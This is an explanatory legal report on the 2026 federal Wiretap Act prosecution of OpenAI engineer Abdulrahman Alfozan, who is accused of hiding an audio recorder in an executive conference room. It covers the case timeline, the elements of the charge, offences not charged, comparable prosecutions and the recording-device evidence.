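# The Criminal Complaint Against OpenAI Engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan

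## The charge and the course of the case

In October 2026 federal prosecutors in San Francisco charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who worked as an engineer at OpenAI, with using or trying to use a hidden device to intercept conversations at the company. According to the US Department of Justice's press release, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff had found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Alfozan faces one count under the Wiretap Act, the federal law against secretly intercepting private communications. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a $250,000 fine and three years of supervised release.

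Alfozan denies the charge and is presumed innocent. He pleaded not guilty on November 6, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the Wall Street Journal. By then he had spent four weeks in custody. A judge had ruled on October 19 that he was a flight risk and had to stay in jail, Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports. On November 24 the same judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which draws on CNBC. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that prosecutors then asked the court to put him back in jail. Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026) gives the trial date as January 20, 2027.

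### Alfozan's career

Prosecutors describe Alfozan simply as an engineer whom OpenAI had employed since July 2025. OpenAI placed him on its product team, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). Much of the other information about his job comes from profiles he appears to have written. In *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, Forlini (2026) took his title, engineering lead, from his LinkedIn page and his work on OpenAI's "Agents Platform" from his X biography. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

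Alfozan spent five years at Meta before joining OpenAI. According to Kanchwala's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* (2026), he was a senior systems engineer there and was also a founding engineer at Nash, which makes AI software for logistics. His LinkedIn page also lists a venture capital firm, according to Al-Monitor's *Saudi employee arrested for allegedly bugging OpenAI office* (2026). He graduated from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2016 and from the University of California, Berkeley in 2025. The FBI gave his citizenship when it announced the arrest but, as Forlini noted, not his US residency status.

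### Timeline

The entries up to October 5 are based on allegations by prosecutors and OpenAI that no court has tested. The installation date is OpenAI's estimate, which the complaint repeats with the words "on or about".

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Alfozan joins OpenAI | US Department of Justice |
| About mid-August to September 16, 2026 | He allegedly questions a "productivity tool", OpenAI's internal AI assistant, about buildings, meeting rooms and where executives sit | Kanchwala |
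| September 24–30 | He allegedly uses his spouse's chatbot account to ask about building, installing and encrypting audio recorders | Forlini |
| About September 28 | Alleged installation of the recorder that the government calls Recording Device 1 | US Department of Justice |
| September 30 | OpenAI's security staff find the recorder during a sweep | Forlini |
| October 5 | Alfozan allegedly re-enters the room and looks behind the television; at about the same date he allegedly leaves a bag holding a similar recorder in another room | Forlini |
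| October 9 | The FBI arrests him and OpenAI dismisses him | Forlini |
| October 12 | Date of the one-way flight to Saudi Arabia that, prosecutors say, he had booked for himself and his family | 凤凰网 |
| October 13 | The court unseals the complaint; Alfozan makes his first appearance and enters no plea | ABC News |
| October 19 | Judge Alex G. Tse orders him held without bail | Al-Monitor |
| November 6 | He pleads not guilty | 凤凰网 |
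| November 17 | Judge Vince Chhabria sets the trial date | Constantin |
| November 24 | Tse orders his release on bond | Bot Mutiny |
| November 25 | Prosecutors move to revoke the release | Focal News |
| December 3 | Date set for the hearing on that motion | Focal News |
| January 20, 2027 | Jury selection | Bot Mutiny |

Press accounts disagree on when the device was planted. Focal News reports that cameras caught Alfozan planting it on October 5. That cannot be right if OpenAI found the device on September 30. It also conflicts with the account prosecutors gave in October, which says that when he returned on October 5, the recorder was no longer behind the television.

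Nine days passed between the discovery and the arrest. OpenAI told Forlini that it had called in the FBI and agreed with the bureau on when to dismiss Alfozan, to avoid disrupting the investigation. The company said that during those nine days it cut off his network access, limited the systems and parts of the office he could reach, put him on leave and took back his work equipment.

### The first statements

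When the complaint became public, OpenAI said it had "no indications" at that time that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system), source code or customer data. That statement left open whether he had recorded conversations in a meeting room, which is what the charge concerns. Al-Monitor reported the same day that it was not clear what the recorder had picked up, if anything. According to Bot Mutiny, by late November prosecutors claimed to have found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations on Alfozan's personal computer.

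According to ABC News, OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to work out what the device was and where it had come from, and so to identify the employee who had planted it. At a trial, this claim would need a witness who could explain how the models produced the answer and what records they used, and who could be cross-examined by the defence.

Senior officials' statements went further than the charge. FBI director Kash Patel said in the Justice Department's release that Alfozan had allegedly hidden the recorder to capture talk about OpenAI's "super intelligence technology". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the phrase does not imply a machine beyond human ability. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, spoke of "foreign threats", and Craig Missakian, the US attorney for the district, spoke of people who "seek to steal our technology".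 Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with theft or spying. EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026) reported on October 24 that investigators were considering an economic espionage charge, which would depend on whether Alfozan planned to share company information with Saudi officials. In mid-November Constantin still counted only one charge, which was not for espionage.

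The defence responded within a day. Alfozan's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and the arrest a surprise, and said Alfozan was proud to work at OpenAI, according to Forlini (2026), in *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*. Combs (2026) quoted another of the lawyer's remarks in the headline *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reported that the defence also asked the public to withhold judgment. Apart from a comment that the ticket to Saudi Arabia was "prepaid", these statements are about Alfozan rather than the evidence. One should not read much into that, because a defence lawyer in the first week of a case has usually seen little beyond the complaint and has good reason not to commit a client to a version of events.

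### From complaint to trial

Under federal law, a felony is a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. To have someone arrested before a grand jury has considered the case, prosecutors file a criminal complaint, a sworn statement of the facts that make up the offence. In this case, an FBI agent supplied those facts in an affidavit, a written statement made under oath. A magistrate judge, who handles the early steps of federal cases, decides whether the complaint and affidavit show probable cause.

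Probable cause means reasonable grounds to believe that the person named committed a crime. Courts have declined to define it as a percentage, but they do not require that guilt be more likely than not. The judge hears only the government's side, and the affidavit may rely on hearsay. An agent can therefore repeat what a company's security staff said they found without those staff giving evidence themselves. A complaint that meets this standard justifies an arrest but gives little indication of how the same facts would hold up if challenged.

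The Fifth Amendment then requires an indictment, a formal charge voted by a grand jury, before a serious federal case can go to trial. A federal grand jury has 16 to 23 members, and at least 12 must vote for the charge. It meets in secret, without the defendant or the defence lawyer. The standard of proof is still probable cause, so an indictment means that a group of citizens, as well as a judge, has found that the charge meets that same standard.

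A grand jury has very probably indicted Alfozan, although 凤凰网 and Constantin report his plea and trial date without mentioning an indictment. A federal defendant does not plead to a felony complaint. The court takes a plea only after an indictment or an "information", a charge that a prosecutor signs alone and that can replace an indictment only if the defendant waives the right to a grand jury. Alfozan entered no plea on October 13 and pleaded not guilty on November 6, so the formal charge probably dates from the weeks between. This timing is consistent with the Speedy Trial Act, under which prosecutors ordinarily have 30 days from arrest to obtain the formal charge, a period that ended on November 8. The charge could be an information, but defendants who waive the grand jury have usually agreed to plead guilty, and Alfozan is contesting the case.

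Once there is an indictment, the trial proceeds on that document rather than the complaint. The affidavit does not go to the jury as proof, so prosecutors have to establish what the FBI agent swore to in October again, using witnesses, recordings and records that satisfy the rules of evidence.

At trial, prosecutors must prove every element of the offence **beyond a reasonable doubt**. The model instruction for federal juries in the western states, including California, defines this as proof that leaves jurors "firmly convinced" of guilt, though it need not remove all possible doubt. All 12 jurors must agree. This standard is so much higher than probable cause that a case based on suspicious circumstances can lead to an arrest, an indictment and months of litigation, and still end in an acquittal.

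Bail hearings use yet another standard. A judge assessing flight risk decides whether the defendant is more likely than not to flee and whether any conditions could contain that risk, not whether the defendant is guilty. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reported that Tse granted release on November 24 after finding insufficient evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government. That finding does not settle the wiretap count, and the October ruling against him did not count towards a conviction.

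### The approach to trial

Tse is a magistrate judge, not a district judge as Al-Monitor reports, and his role has been to decide on custody. Chhabria is the district judge. On November 17, he set the trial date after the defence asked for a speedy trial. The Speedy Trial Act ordinarily requires a trial to begin within 70 days of the formal charge or the defendant's first appearance in the trial court, whichever is later, excluding certain periods such as the time a court spends on pending motions. The trial date, January 20, is 75 days after the plea, which is quick for a case that involves encrypted devices and a large quantity of audio.

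The speed of the case leaves less time to exchange evidence. Prosecutors must let the defence inspect the material they intend to use at trial and must hand over evidence that favours the defendant. Chhabria said at the hearing that he was worried the defence was not getting everything it should, according to a Courthouse News report that Constantin cites. Prosecutors had until November 24 to turn over FBI reports.

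They were also contesting the defence's plan to review the evidence with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Constantin does not say why. The prosecutors say some of the recordings may contain OpenAI's trade secrets, which would be one reason to object to sending them through a competitor's system.

The court granted bond a week after that hearing. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that Alfozan was to pay $500,000 himself and three long-standing friends were to guarantee the rest. His lawyer, David Rizk, said Alfozan would wear an ankle monitor. Focal News reported that he left jail around Thanksgiving. On November 25, the day after Tse's ruling, prosecutors moved to revoke his release. They argued that his ties to Saudi Arabia gave him as much reason to leave the country as when the court first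 detained him. His lawyer replied that he was complying with every condition and did not intend to flee. The court scheduled a hearing on the motion for the afternoon of December 3. Alfozan stays free on bond until the trial unless a judge grants the motion.

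## What federal wiretap law requires prosecutors to prove

The central prohibition of the 1968 Wiretap Act is section 2511 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023). The complaint against Alfozan relies on section 2511(1)(b), according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026). That paragraph makes it a crime to intentionally use, or endeavor to use, a device to intercept an oral communication in any of five situations that bring the matter within federal authority.

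To convict Alfozan, a jury would have to agree that he was the person responsible, that he intentionally used or tried to use a device to intercept an oral communication, and that at least one of the five situations applied.

The paragraph just before it, 2511(1)(a), looks easier for prosecutors because it forbids intercepting any wire, oral or electronic communication, without listing specific situations. Congress included both paragraphs because it has no general power to write criminal law and must rely on a specific power, usually its power over interstate commerce. A telephone call uses an interstate network, but a conversation in a room may have no connection with another state. Lawmakers in 1968 doubted that they could ban all bugging of rooms, so they added a paragraph that lists the required federal connections. Prosecutors who use it must prove one more thing, but they avoid a dispute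 over whether Congress had the power to make the conduct a crime.

### Intent

The original Act punished people who intercepted communications "willfully", which in criminal law often means that the defendant knew the conduct was illegal. Congress replaced that word with "intentionally" in 1986, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind federal trial judges in California, interpreted the new word in United States v. Christensen (2016). That case arose from the wiretapping business of the Hollywood private investigator Anthony Pellicano. The court's test was whether the defendant acted consciously and deliberately with the goal of intercepting communications. An honest belief that the interception was lawful is no defence.

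This rule protects someone who accidentally leaves a phone recording in a meeting room, but not someone who hides a recorder for a good cause. An employee who bugs executives to expose wrongdoing has the same intent under the rule as one who does it for a competitor or a foreign state. If Alfozan made any recordings, prosecutors therefore do not have to show what he planned to do with them or for whom he made them.

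Bot Mutiny reports that William Pernik, who spoke for Alfozan in October, told the BBC the defence would investigate "who was responsible and any possible reasons why". If someone else planted the recorder without Alfozan's involvement, he is not guilty. If he was involved, his reasons would help him at trial only if they showed that he was not trying to capture speech at all. Otherwise they would mainly affect the sentence.

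### The device and the conversation

Section 2510 of the U.S. Code chapter *Wire and Electronic Communications Interception and Interception of Oral Communications* (2011) gives special meanings to several of the terms in section 2511.

A "device" is any apparatus that "can be used" to intercept a communication. The definition excludes ordinary telephone equipment in normal business use and hearing aids that restore no more than normal hearing. A working audio recorder easily qualifies. Because the words "can be used" require some capability, prosecutors would want an expert to testify that the recorder could pick up speech from where it sat.

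An "oral communication" is speech by a person who shows that they expect nobody to be intercepting it, in circumstances that justify the expectation. Congress took the idea from Katz v. United States, a 1967 case in which the Supreme Court held that FBI agents needed a warrant to record a man's calls from a public telephone booth. The speakers must have behaved as though the conversation was private (the subjective test), and a reasonable observer must agree that they were entitled to expect privacy (the objective test).

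Both halves concern the people in the room, so OpenAI staff who met there are the natural witnesses. According to the US Department of Justice's summary of the complaint, meetings in the room often dealt with unpublished research, product plans, commercial relationships and dealings with government. Such secrecy helps to show that the speakers expected privacy, although the Act does not require the subject to be important and also covers a chat about lunch behind a closed door.

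In United States v. McIntyre (1978), a case about a microphone hidden in an assistant police chief's office, the Ninth Circuit held that an office does not need to be sealed to give its occupant reasonable privacy. The office door had been open and a clerk worked nearby. The defence could argue that a company meeting room is a shared space where colleagues come and go, but an executive conference room during a confidential meeting is a stronger case for privacy than the office in McIntyre.

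Paragraph (b) covers only oral communications, and a voice is legally a "wire communication" while it travels over a network. The defence might therefore argue that the charge does not cover the words of people who joined a meeting by video and were heard through a television. That argument would have little effect as long as somebody in the room was also talking.

To "intercept" a communication means to acquire its contents with a device, and "contents" includes any information about its substance or meaning. In Noel v. Hall (2009), a civil case about taped telephone calls, the Ninth Circuit said that a recorder acquires the contents when it captures the sound, and that playing the recording later is not a new interception. A person can therefore intercept a meeting without ever listening to it, and encrypting the recording makes the interception harder to prove but does not undo it.

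### The link to interstate commerce

Section 2511(1)(b) lists five situations, and prosecutors need only one.

| Clause | What it requires | Fit with a recorder in an office |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | The device is attached to, or sends a signal through, a wire or cable used in wire communication | Doubtful: the recorder was in a television's USB port, which is not a telephone line |
| (ii) | The device transmits communications by radio, or interferes with radio transmission | Depends on whether the recorder could send audio over Wi-Fi or a similar link |
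| (iii) | The person knows, or has reason to know, that the device or a part of it went through the mail or crossed a state or national border | Possible for almost any electronic device, but requires proof of what the person knew |
| (iv) | The conduct takes place on the premises of a business whose operations affect interstate or foreign commerce, or obtains or aims to obtain information about such a business's operations | Direct |
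| (v) | The person acts in the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico or a US territory | None |

Clause (iv) fits this case closely. OpenAI sells its products across the United States and abroad, which one company witness could quickly establish. Of the clause's two alternatives, the one about premises is simpler for prosecutors because it depends only on where the conduct took place. The alternative about information would also fit the government's account, but prosecutors would have to prove what the recorder was for unless it had actually obtained such information.

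### Why "endeavors to use" matters

Federal law has no general crime of attempt, so a failed bank robbery or fraud is a federal crime only because a specific statute makes it one. Section 2511 covers failed interceptions by including anyone who "endeavors to use" a device to intercept, and it sets the same maximum penalty whether the effort succeeds or fails. Without those words, a person who hid a recorder with a dead battery might have committed no federal wiretap offence.

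The Supreme Court has read "endeavor" broadly in a related area, the law against jury tampering. In United States v. Russell (1921), a man had approached a potential juror's wife to find out how her husband might lean. The Court held that Congress had chosen "endeavor" to avoid the technicalities of "attempt", such as how close to success a person must come, and that the word covers any effort to accomplish the forbidden purpose. In Osborn v. United States (1966), the Court went further and upheld a conviction for a plan that could not have succeeded. A lawyer had asked a man to offer a juror a bribe, but the man was working for the government and never contacted the juror.

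These decisions interpret a different statute, so they guide a court applying the Wiretap Act but do not bind it. The argument for following them is still strong, because Congress used the same verb in 1968, decades after Russell, and put it beside "uses" in a way that would make little sense if both verbs required a captured conversation.

Under this rule, prosecutors could convict Alfozan without playing a recording. They would need to prove that he put, or helped put, a working recorder in the room to capture private conversations. It would not matter whether a meeting took place while the recorder was there, or whether the FBI could read its memory card. This helps explain how the government could file the complaint in October, when the card's contents were encrypted and weeks before prosecutors said they had found audio files on his computer.

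To prove an "endeavor" to intercept, prosecutors must still identify the right person and show that this person deliberately tried to capture private speech. Someone who places a recorder to capture the noise of a faulty air conditioner, for example, has not endeavored to intercept anything. Prosecutors do not legally need a successful recording, but it is often the best evidence of what its maker was trying to do. Without one, they must rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence of purpose.

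Section 2515 of the Act also keeps intercepted conversations out of evidence when disclosing them would violate the Act. In January 1973, during the trial of the Watergate burglars, the federal appeals court in Washington barred testimony about the contents of tapped calls after people on those calls objected. The people whose conversations Alfozan allegedly recorded may well not object, since OpenAI called in the FBI. But the company has its own reasons to keep confidential meetings out of a public trial, and under the "endeavor" wording, prosecutors could present much less of them.

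### Penalties

Section 2511 itself sets only one of the maximum penalties Alfozan faces, the five years in prison. The three years of supervised release come from a general sentencing law. During that time, a probation officer monitors the person, and a judge can send them back to custody for breaking the conditions. Under section 2511, an offender "shall be fined under this title", which refers to the general limit of $250,000 for federal felonies. Until 1986, the Act set its own maximum fine of $10,000, alongside the same five-year maximum prison term, according to the U.S. Code.

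First offenders rarely receive the maximum. The federal Sentencing Guidelines, which judges must consider but need not follow, have long set a base range of four to ten months for this offence when the defendant has no criminal record. The range rises if the purpose was commercial advantage or economic gain, and it can rise much further if the interception was used to commit another, more serious crime. Motive can therefore affect the sentence even though it plays no formal part in the verdict, and the judge decides it on a lower standard of proof than the jury applies to guilt.

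### One-party consent

Under section 2511(2)(d) of the federal wiretap law, a private person may secretly record a conversation if that person is a party to it or if one of the parties has agreed in advance. Lawyers call this the one-party consent rule.

Suppose an employee tapes a recorder under a conference table and returns to his desk before four colleagues meet in the room. He is not a party to their conversation and none of them has consented, so the exception does not apply, even if he owns the recorder, has a badge that opens the door, or could have joined the meeting by asking. If one of the four had agreed to the plan beforehand, federal law would ordinarily allow the recording.

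If the employee attends the meeting and records it on a phone in his pocket, the recording is lawful under the federal Act because he is a party, even if company policy forbids it and his employer dismisses him. If he then goes out for ten minutes and leaves the phone recording in the room, the exception for parties doesn't cover what it records while he is gone. The exception applies to conversations, so a single audio file can contain both lawful and unlawful recording.

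The exception does not apply if the person makes the recording "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act", a tort being a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy. The standard example is recording a colleague in order to blackmail him. The Ninth Circuit read this limit narrowly in Sussman v. American Broadcasting Companies (1999), in which a television reporter had taken a job at a telephone psychic company and filmed her co-workers with a hidden camera. The court held that the limit depends on what the person intended to do with the recording, and that breaking some other law by making it is not enough. On that reading, an employee who attends a meeting and secretly records it in order to steal a trade secret could lose the exception, because the theft is a separate crime.

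California law is stricter. Section 632 of the state's Penal Code requires the consent of all parties before anyone records a confidential conversation, which broadly means one where a participant reasonably expects that nobody is listening in or recording. A violation can bring up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $2,500. The employee with the phone in his pocket may therefore break state law even if he complies with federal law. Alfozan's case is in federal court, so the jury would not decide whether he violated section 632.

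The Justice Department has alleged facts that would rule out the federal exception for parties to a conversation. It says Alfozan had no authority to enter the executive conference room or take part in meetings there. Lack of authority is not an element of the offence, and a senior executive who hid a recorder and left the room would be just as guilty. But the allegation makes it harder for Alfozan to claim that he was a party to the conversations. The issue could be more complicated for the audio files that prosecutors say they found later. If he took part in one of those conversations, the exception would probably cover that recording, and prosecutors would have to rely on other recordings.

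### Offences that prosecutors have not charged

Three other federal crimes would match the public talk of theft and spying more closely than the wiretap count does. To convict on any of them, prosecutors would have to prove everything listed for that crime in the second column below beyond a reasonable doubt.

| Offence | What prosecutors would have to prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | That the defendant took or copied a trade secret, or tried to; that he meant it to benefit someone other than its owner economically; and that he intended or knew that the owner would suffer harm | 10 years |
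| Economic espionage (section 1831) | That the defendant took or copied a trade secret, or tried to, and intended or knew that this would benefit a foreign government or a body or agent acting for one | 15 years |
| Acting as a foreign agent without notice (section 951) | That the defendant agreed to act in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government or official, did so, and had not notified the Attorney General | 10 years |

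A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Spoken information can qualify, but a recording of executives discussing a hiring decision may contain no trade secret, even if the discussion was confidential. To prove a completed theft, prosecutors would have to identify particular information from particular conversations and call witnesses to explain its value. They can avoid some of this by charging an attempt. In United States v. Hsu (1998), a case about a plan to steal the manufacturing process for a cancer drug, another federal appeals court held that an attempt does not require a real trade secret if the defendant believes he is trying to steal one. The difficulty would then be proving what he believed.

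Economic espionage replaces the requirement of harm to the owner with a requirement of a foreign beneficiary. The benefit need not be economic, and the foreign government need not have asked for anything. An engineer who took a secret on his own initiative, planning to offer it to a ministry, could be guilty. Investigators were reportedly considering this charge in October.

Section 951, by contrast, does not require that a secret be involved, and the agent's acts may be legal in themselves, but there must be an agreement to work under a foreign government's direction or control. Friendship with officials, or a job or payment from them, is not enough without such an agreement. News reports often describe the crime as acting as an "unregistered" agent, which can lead readers to confuse Section 951 with the Foreign Agents Registration Act, a separate law that deals mainly with lobbying and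 publicity for foreign interests.

The defence has used this gap between what Alfozan is charged with and what prosecutors suspect. In its November motion for release, it said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete. Judge Tse said at the bail hearing that the government had "no spy story", The Jerusalem Post reported.

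### The Abouammo and Ding cases

Two earlier prosecutions by the same US attorney's office show what evidence the more serious charges have required.

Ahmad Abouammo managed media partnerships for the Middle East at Twitter. The Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot* alleged that he and two other men had obtained private information from users' accounts and passed it to Saudi officials. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2020) includes a charge under section 951. At trial, prosecutors connected his searches of Saudi critics' accounts to an official close to the Saudi crown prince, who had given him a luxury watch and later sent him $300,000. The defence said he had been doing his job and the watch was a customary gift. In August 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as a foreign agent and of five other counts, and acquitted him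 of five more. The judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in December 2024 but ordered a new sentencing. A year later the Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal about a different count, which accused him of falsifying a document during the investigation. The issue was whether prosecutors could try that count in San Francisco when he had created the document in Seattle, not whether they had proved he was a Saudi agent.

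The jury in that case heard evidence that the official wanted information and that Abouammo looked it up and received money and a gift. Prosecutors in Alfozan's case have described contacts with Saudi officials but have not publicly alleged such an exchange. They would not necessarily need a full account before filing a charge, because a criminal complaint requires only probable cause. In 2025 the same office used one to charge two Chinese nationals with acting for China without notice, according to the Justice Department. Prosecutors charged Alfozan only with wiretapping in October, which suggests either that they did not think they had probable cause for a section 951 charge or that they preferred to wait.

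Linwei Ding was a software engineer at Google. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* announced four counts of trade secret theft against him and said he had secretly worked for two companies in China while taking Google's AI technology. Prosecutors could show exactly what he took because he had uploaded Google's files to a personal account. The files described the chips and software Google uses to train large AI models, and Google engineers could explain the files' value.

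In February 2025, eleven months after Ding was first indicted, a new indictment expanded the case to seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Prosecutors based the espionage counts partly on his application to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government, in which he wrote of helping China to build computing infrastructure of international standard. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026. Judge Vince Chhabria, who presided over the trial, now has Alfozan's case.

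Prosecutors could still ask a grand jury to add counts against Alfozan, as they did in Ding's case, although a trial on January 20 leaves them little time to do so without a delay, which the defence would oppose. They could also bring a separate case later. The Constitution forbids a second trial for the same offence, but under the test in Blockburger v. United States (1932), two crimes are different offences if each requires proof of a fact that the other does not. Wiretapping requires a device aimed at private speech, while economic espionage requires a trade secret and a foreign beneficiary. An acquittal in January would therefore not automatically prevent a later espionage charge, but it could restrict one, because prosecutors may not retry a fact that the first jury necessarily decided in the defendant's favour, such as whether he planted the recorder.

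## The recording devices and the audio files

The physical evidence against Alfozan consists mainly of two small circuit boards. OpenAI staff found one behind a television on September 30 and the other in his bag on October 5. In late November, prosecutors added audio files that they say were on his personal computer. These files could show that he succeeded in recording private meetings, but their dates are hard to reconcile with the recorder described in the complaint.

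### The sweep of September 30

OpenAI has a technical surveillance countermeasures team that searches its offices for hidden microphones, cameras and transmitters. Such teams generally use radio receivers to detect devices that are transmitting, and search by hand for those that are not. OpenAI told Forlini that this team found Recording Device 1. Toilet paper hid the recorder, and the television's USB port could have powered it.

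The sweep may have been routine, or OpenAI may already have suspected something. Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, asked the company whether Alfozan's questions to its productivity tool had alerted it before the discovery, and had received no reply by October 14. If OpenAI was already watching him, his lawyers will want the records that explain why, to ask whether the company settled on a suspect too early. The date of the previous sweep would also help show when the recorder was placed. If the team had looked behind the television a week earlier and found nothing, the recorder cannot have been there for most of September.

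OpenAI's estimate that someone installed the recorder on or about September 28 may rest partly on its firmware, the program stored on the board. According to Gioino, the FBI agent's affidavit gives September 28 as the day the firmware was compiled, or converted from a programmer's code into a form the chip can run. Compiling software often stamps the result with the date on the computer's clock. If the clock was right, this version of the firmware did not exist before September 28. The stamp does not show who put the board behind the television, or whether the same board had been there earlier with different software. OpenAI had no camera in the room at the time.

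### The board

Gioino identifies the recorder as a Seeed XIAO ESP32-S3 Sense, a thumb-sized development board made by a company in Shenzhen. Development boards are small computers that buyers program for their own purposes. Hobbyists and students use them for projects like voice-controlled lamps and wildlife cameras, and engineers use them to test product ideas before designing their own hardware. This model usually sells for less than $30.

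The board's main chip combines a processor with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth radios. The board also has a microphone that turns sound into digital data and a slot for a microSD card, a removable memory card. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested after hiding recording device in conference room*, noted that the board can also take a camera, but the charge concerns only sound. In United States v. Koyomejian (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that the wiretap statute does not regulate silent video.

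The board does not record anything until someone loads recording firmware onto it, so the firmware is more useful as evidence than the hardware. An examiner who can read the firmware could tell whether the device saved speech, encrypted the recordings or sent audio anywhere. The firmware might also contain a network name or password that points to a particular person. Prosecutors say that Alfozan developed the recorder with the help of a chatbot. A match between code from those chats and code on the board would be much harder to explain than his ownership of a common product.

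### The memory card

OpenAI made a forensic copy of the recorder's memory card. A forensic copy contains all the data an examiner can read from a card, including remnants of deleted files, and lets specialists work without altering the original. But according to Gioino, the FBI agent wrote that "none of the files on it could be recovered or decrypted". Prosecutors therefore had the recorder when they filed the complaint, but no audio from it.

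The US Department of Justice said in a press release that OpenAI had "determined" that the contents were encrypted, and OpenAI has said the same. The agent, writing under oath, said only that they "may have been" encrypted. The department appears to have repeated the result of a single examination by OpenAI, which says it was the victim.

The agent had a technical reason to be cautious, because well-encrypted data looks like random noise, and data from a damaged card or a faulty program can also be unreadable. An examiner can often tell encrypted data from corrupted data by looking for the markers that encryption software leaves on a card, or for encryption code in the firmware. Prosecutors may be able to replace "may have been" with something more definite by trial.

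Prosecutors would benefit from showing that the audio files are encrypted rather than corrupted. Encryption would suggest that whoever built the recorder wanted to stop other people from playing its contents, which would be a strange precaution for a forgotten gadget or an innocent experiment. A corrupted card would not be evidence of purpose, and it would raise the possibility that the recorder never worked properly. Prosecutors would then need other evidence that the device could record speech from behind a television.

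Even an unreadable card can provide some evidence, because encryption usually conceals a file's contents but not its size. A large amount of data would be consistent with two days of recording, while an almost empty card would suggest that the device captured little. Finding the decryption key on one of Alfozan's computers would be more valuable, because investigators could then play the recordings and link him directly to the device.

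The prosecution will need OpenAI's employees to testify about this, because they took the recorder out of the television and copied the card themselves. When examiners copy data, they normally calculate a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data. A defence expert can then check that the copy in court matches the original card. If OpenAI's staff did not calculate a hash, or kept poor notes of who handled the recorder, the defence could argue that the evidence is unreliable. Judges usually let the jury weigh such gaps rather than exclude the evidence.

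### Whether the recorder was sophisticated

OpenAI called the device it found a "sophisticated recording device" (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices*). The company told Forlini that it used this description because the device was designed to evade detection and had advanced encryption, audio monitoring and a way to transfer data that would escape monitoring.

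The hardware does not match the description. The recorder, which was disguised with toilet paper, is a mass-produced part, and the manufacturer's brand is legible in the FBI's photograph. For comparison, in 1945 Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a microphone that had no power supply and worked only when Soviet agents aimed a radio beam at it. The Americans did not find it until 1952.

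OpenAI's claims are about the software, and they vary in strength. Strong encryption is free, well documented and available for cheap chips, so a programmer only has to use it correctly to keep even a large technology company from breaking it. Audio monitoring, presumably the ability to listen live, is also within the reach of a competent engineer, especially one with an AI coding assistant. The claim about data transfer is potentially more serious. If someone designed the recorder to send audio out of the building undetected by OpenAI's network monitoring, that person had considered the company's particular defences. Outsiders cannot judge whether the recorder was designed this way without the firmware.

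OpenAI says it used its AI models to identify the board, which cannot have been difficult because the brand name was on it. The models may have been more useful for analysing the software.

The devices are probably best described as cheap hobbyist boards running custom software. A person acting alone could build them, and an intelligence service might choose the same board because anyone can buy it, so the hardware is little evidence of who might have been responsible. The Wiretap Act does not distinguish between crude and advanced devices, so prosecutors do not have to defend OpenAI's description of the devices.

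### The bag in the printer room

According to Gioino's account of the court papers, Alfozan left a bag in a printer room on October 5, the day a camera allegedly filmed him looking behind the television. OpenAI's security staff searched the bag, found his wallet, his identification and a second Seeed recording board, and removed the board. Alfozan told the company that he had lost the bag, and he collected it from the lost and found at about noon the next day.

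He then sent OpenAI a written message saying that some of his things had been "stolen". He listed a credit card, about $500 in cash, two AirPods, a headphone, sunglasses and a power bank, but did not mention a recorder.

Prosecutors can argue that he left the board off the list because he knew what it was for, and that someone with a harmless reason for carrying it would have asked for it back with everything else. The inference is reasonable but not especially strong, because a person who believes he has lost $500 and a credit card may not bother to report a cheap circuit board, or may not have noticed it was gone.

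It is also unclear whether the other items reported missing in the message were in fact gone. If they were, someone besides the security staff may have opened the bag, and the defence could suggest that this person put the board there. If only the board was missing, prosecutors could call the message a false report, perhaps one meant to find out what security knew. Photographs or a written inventory made when the staff opened the bag would resolve much of this.

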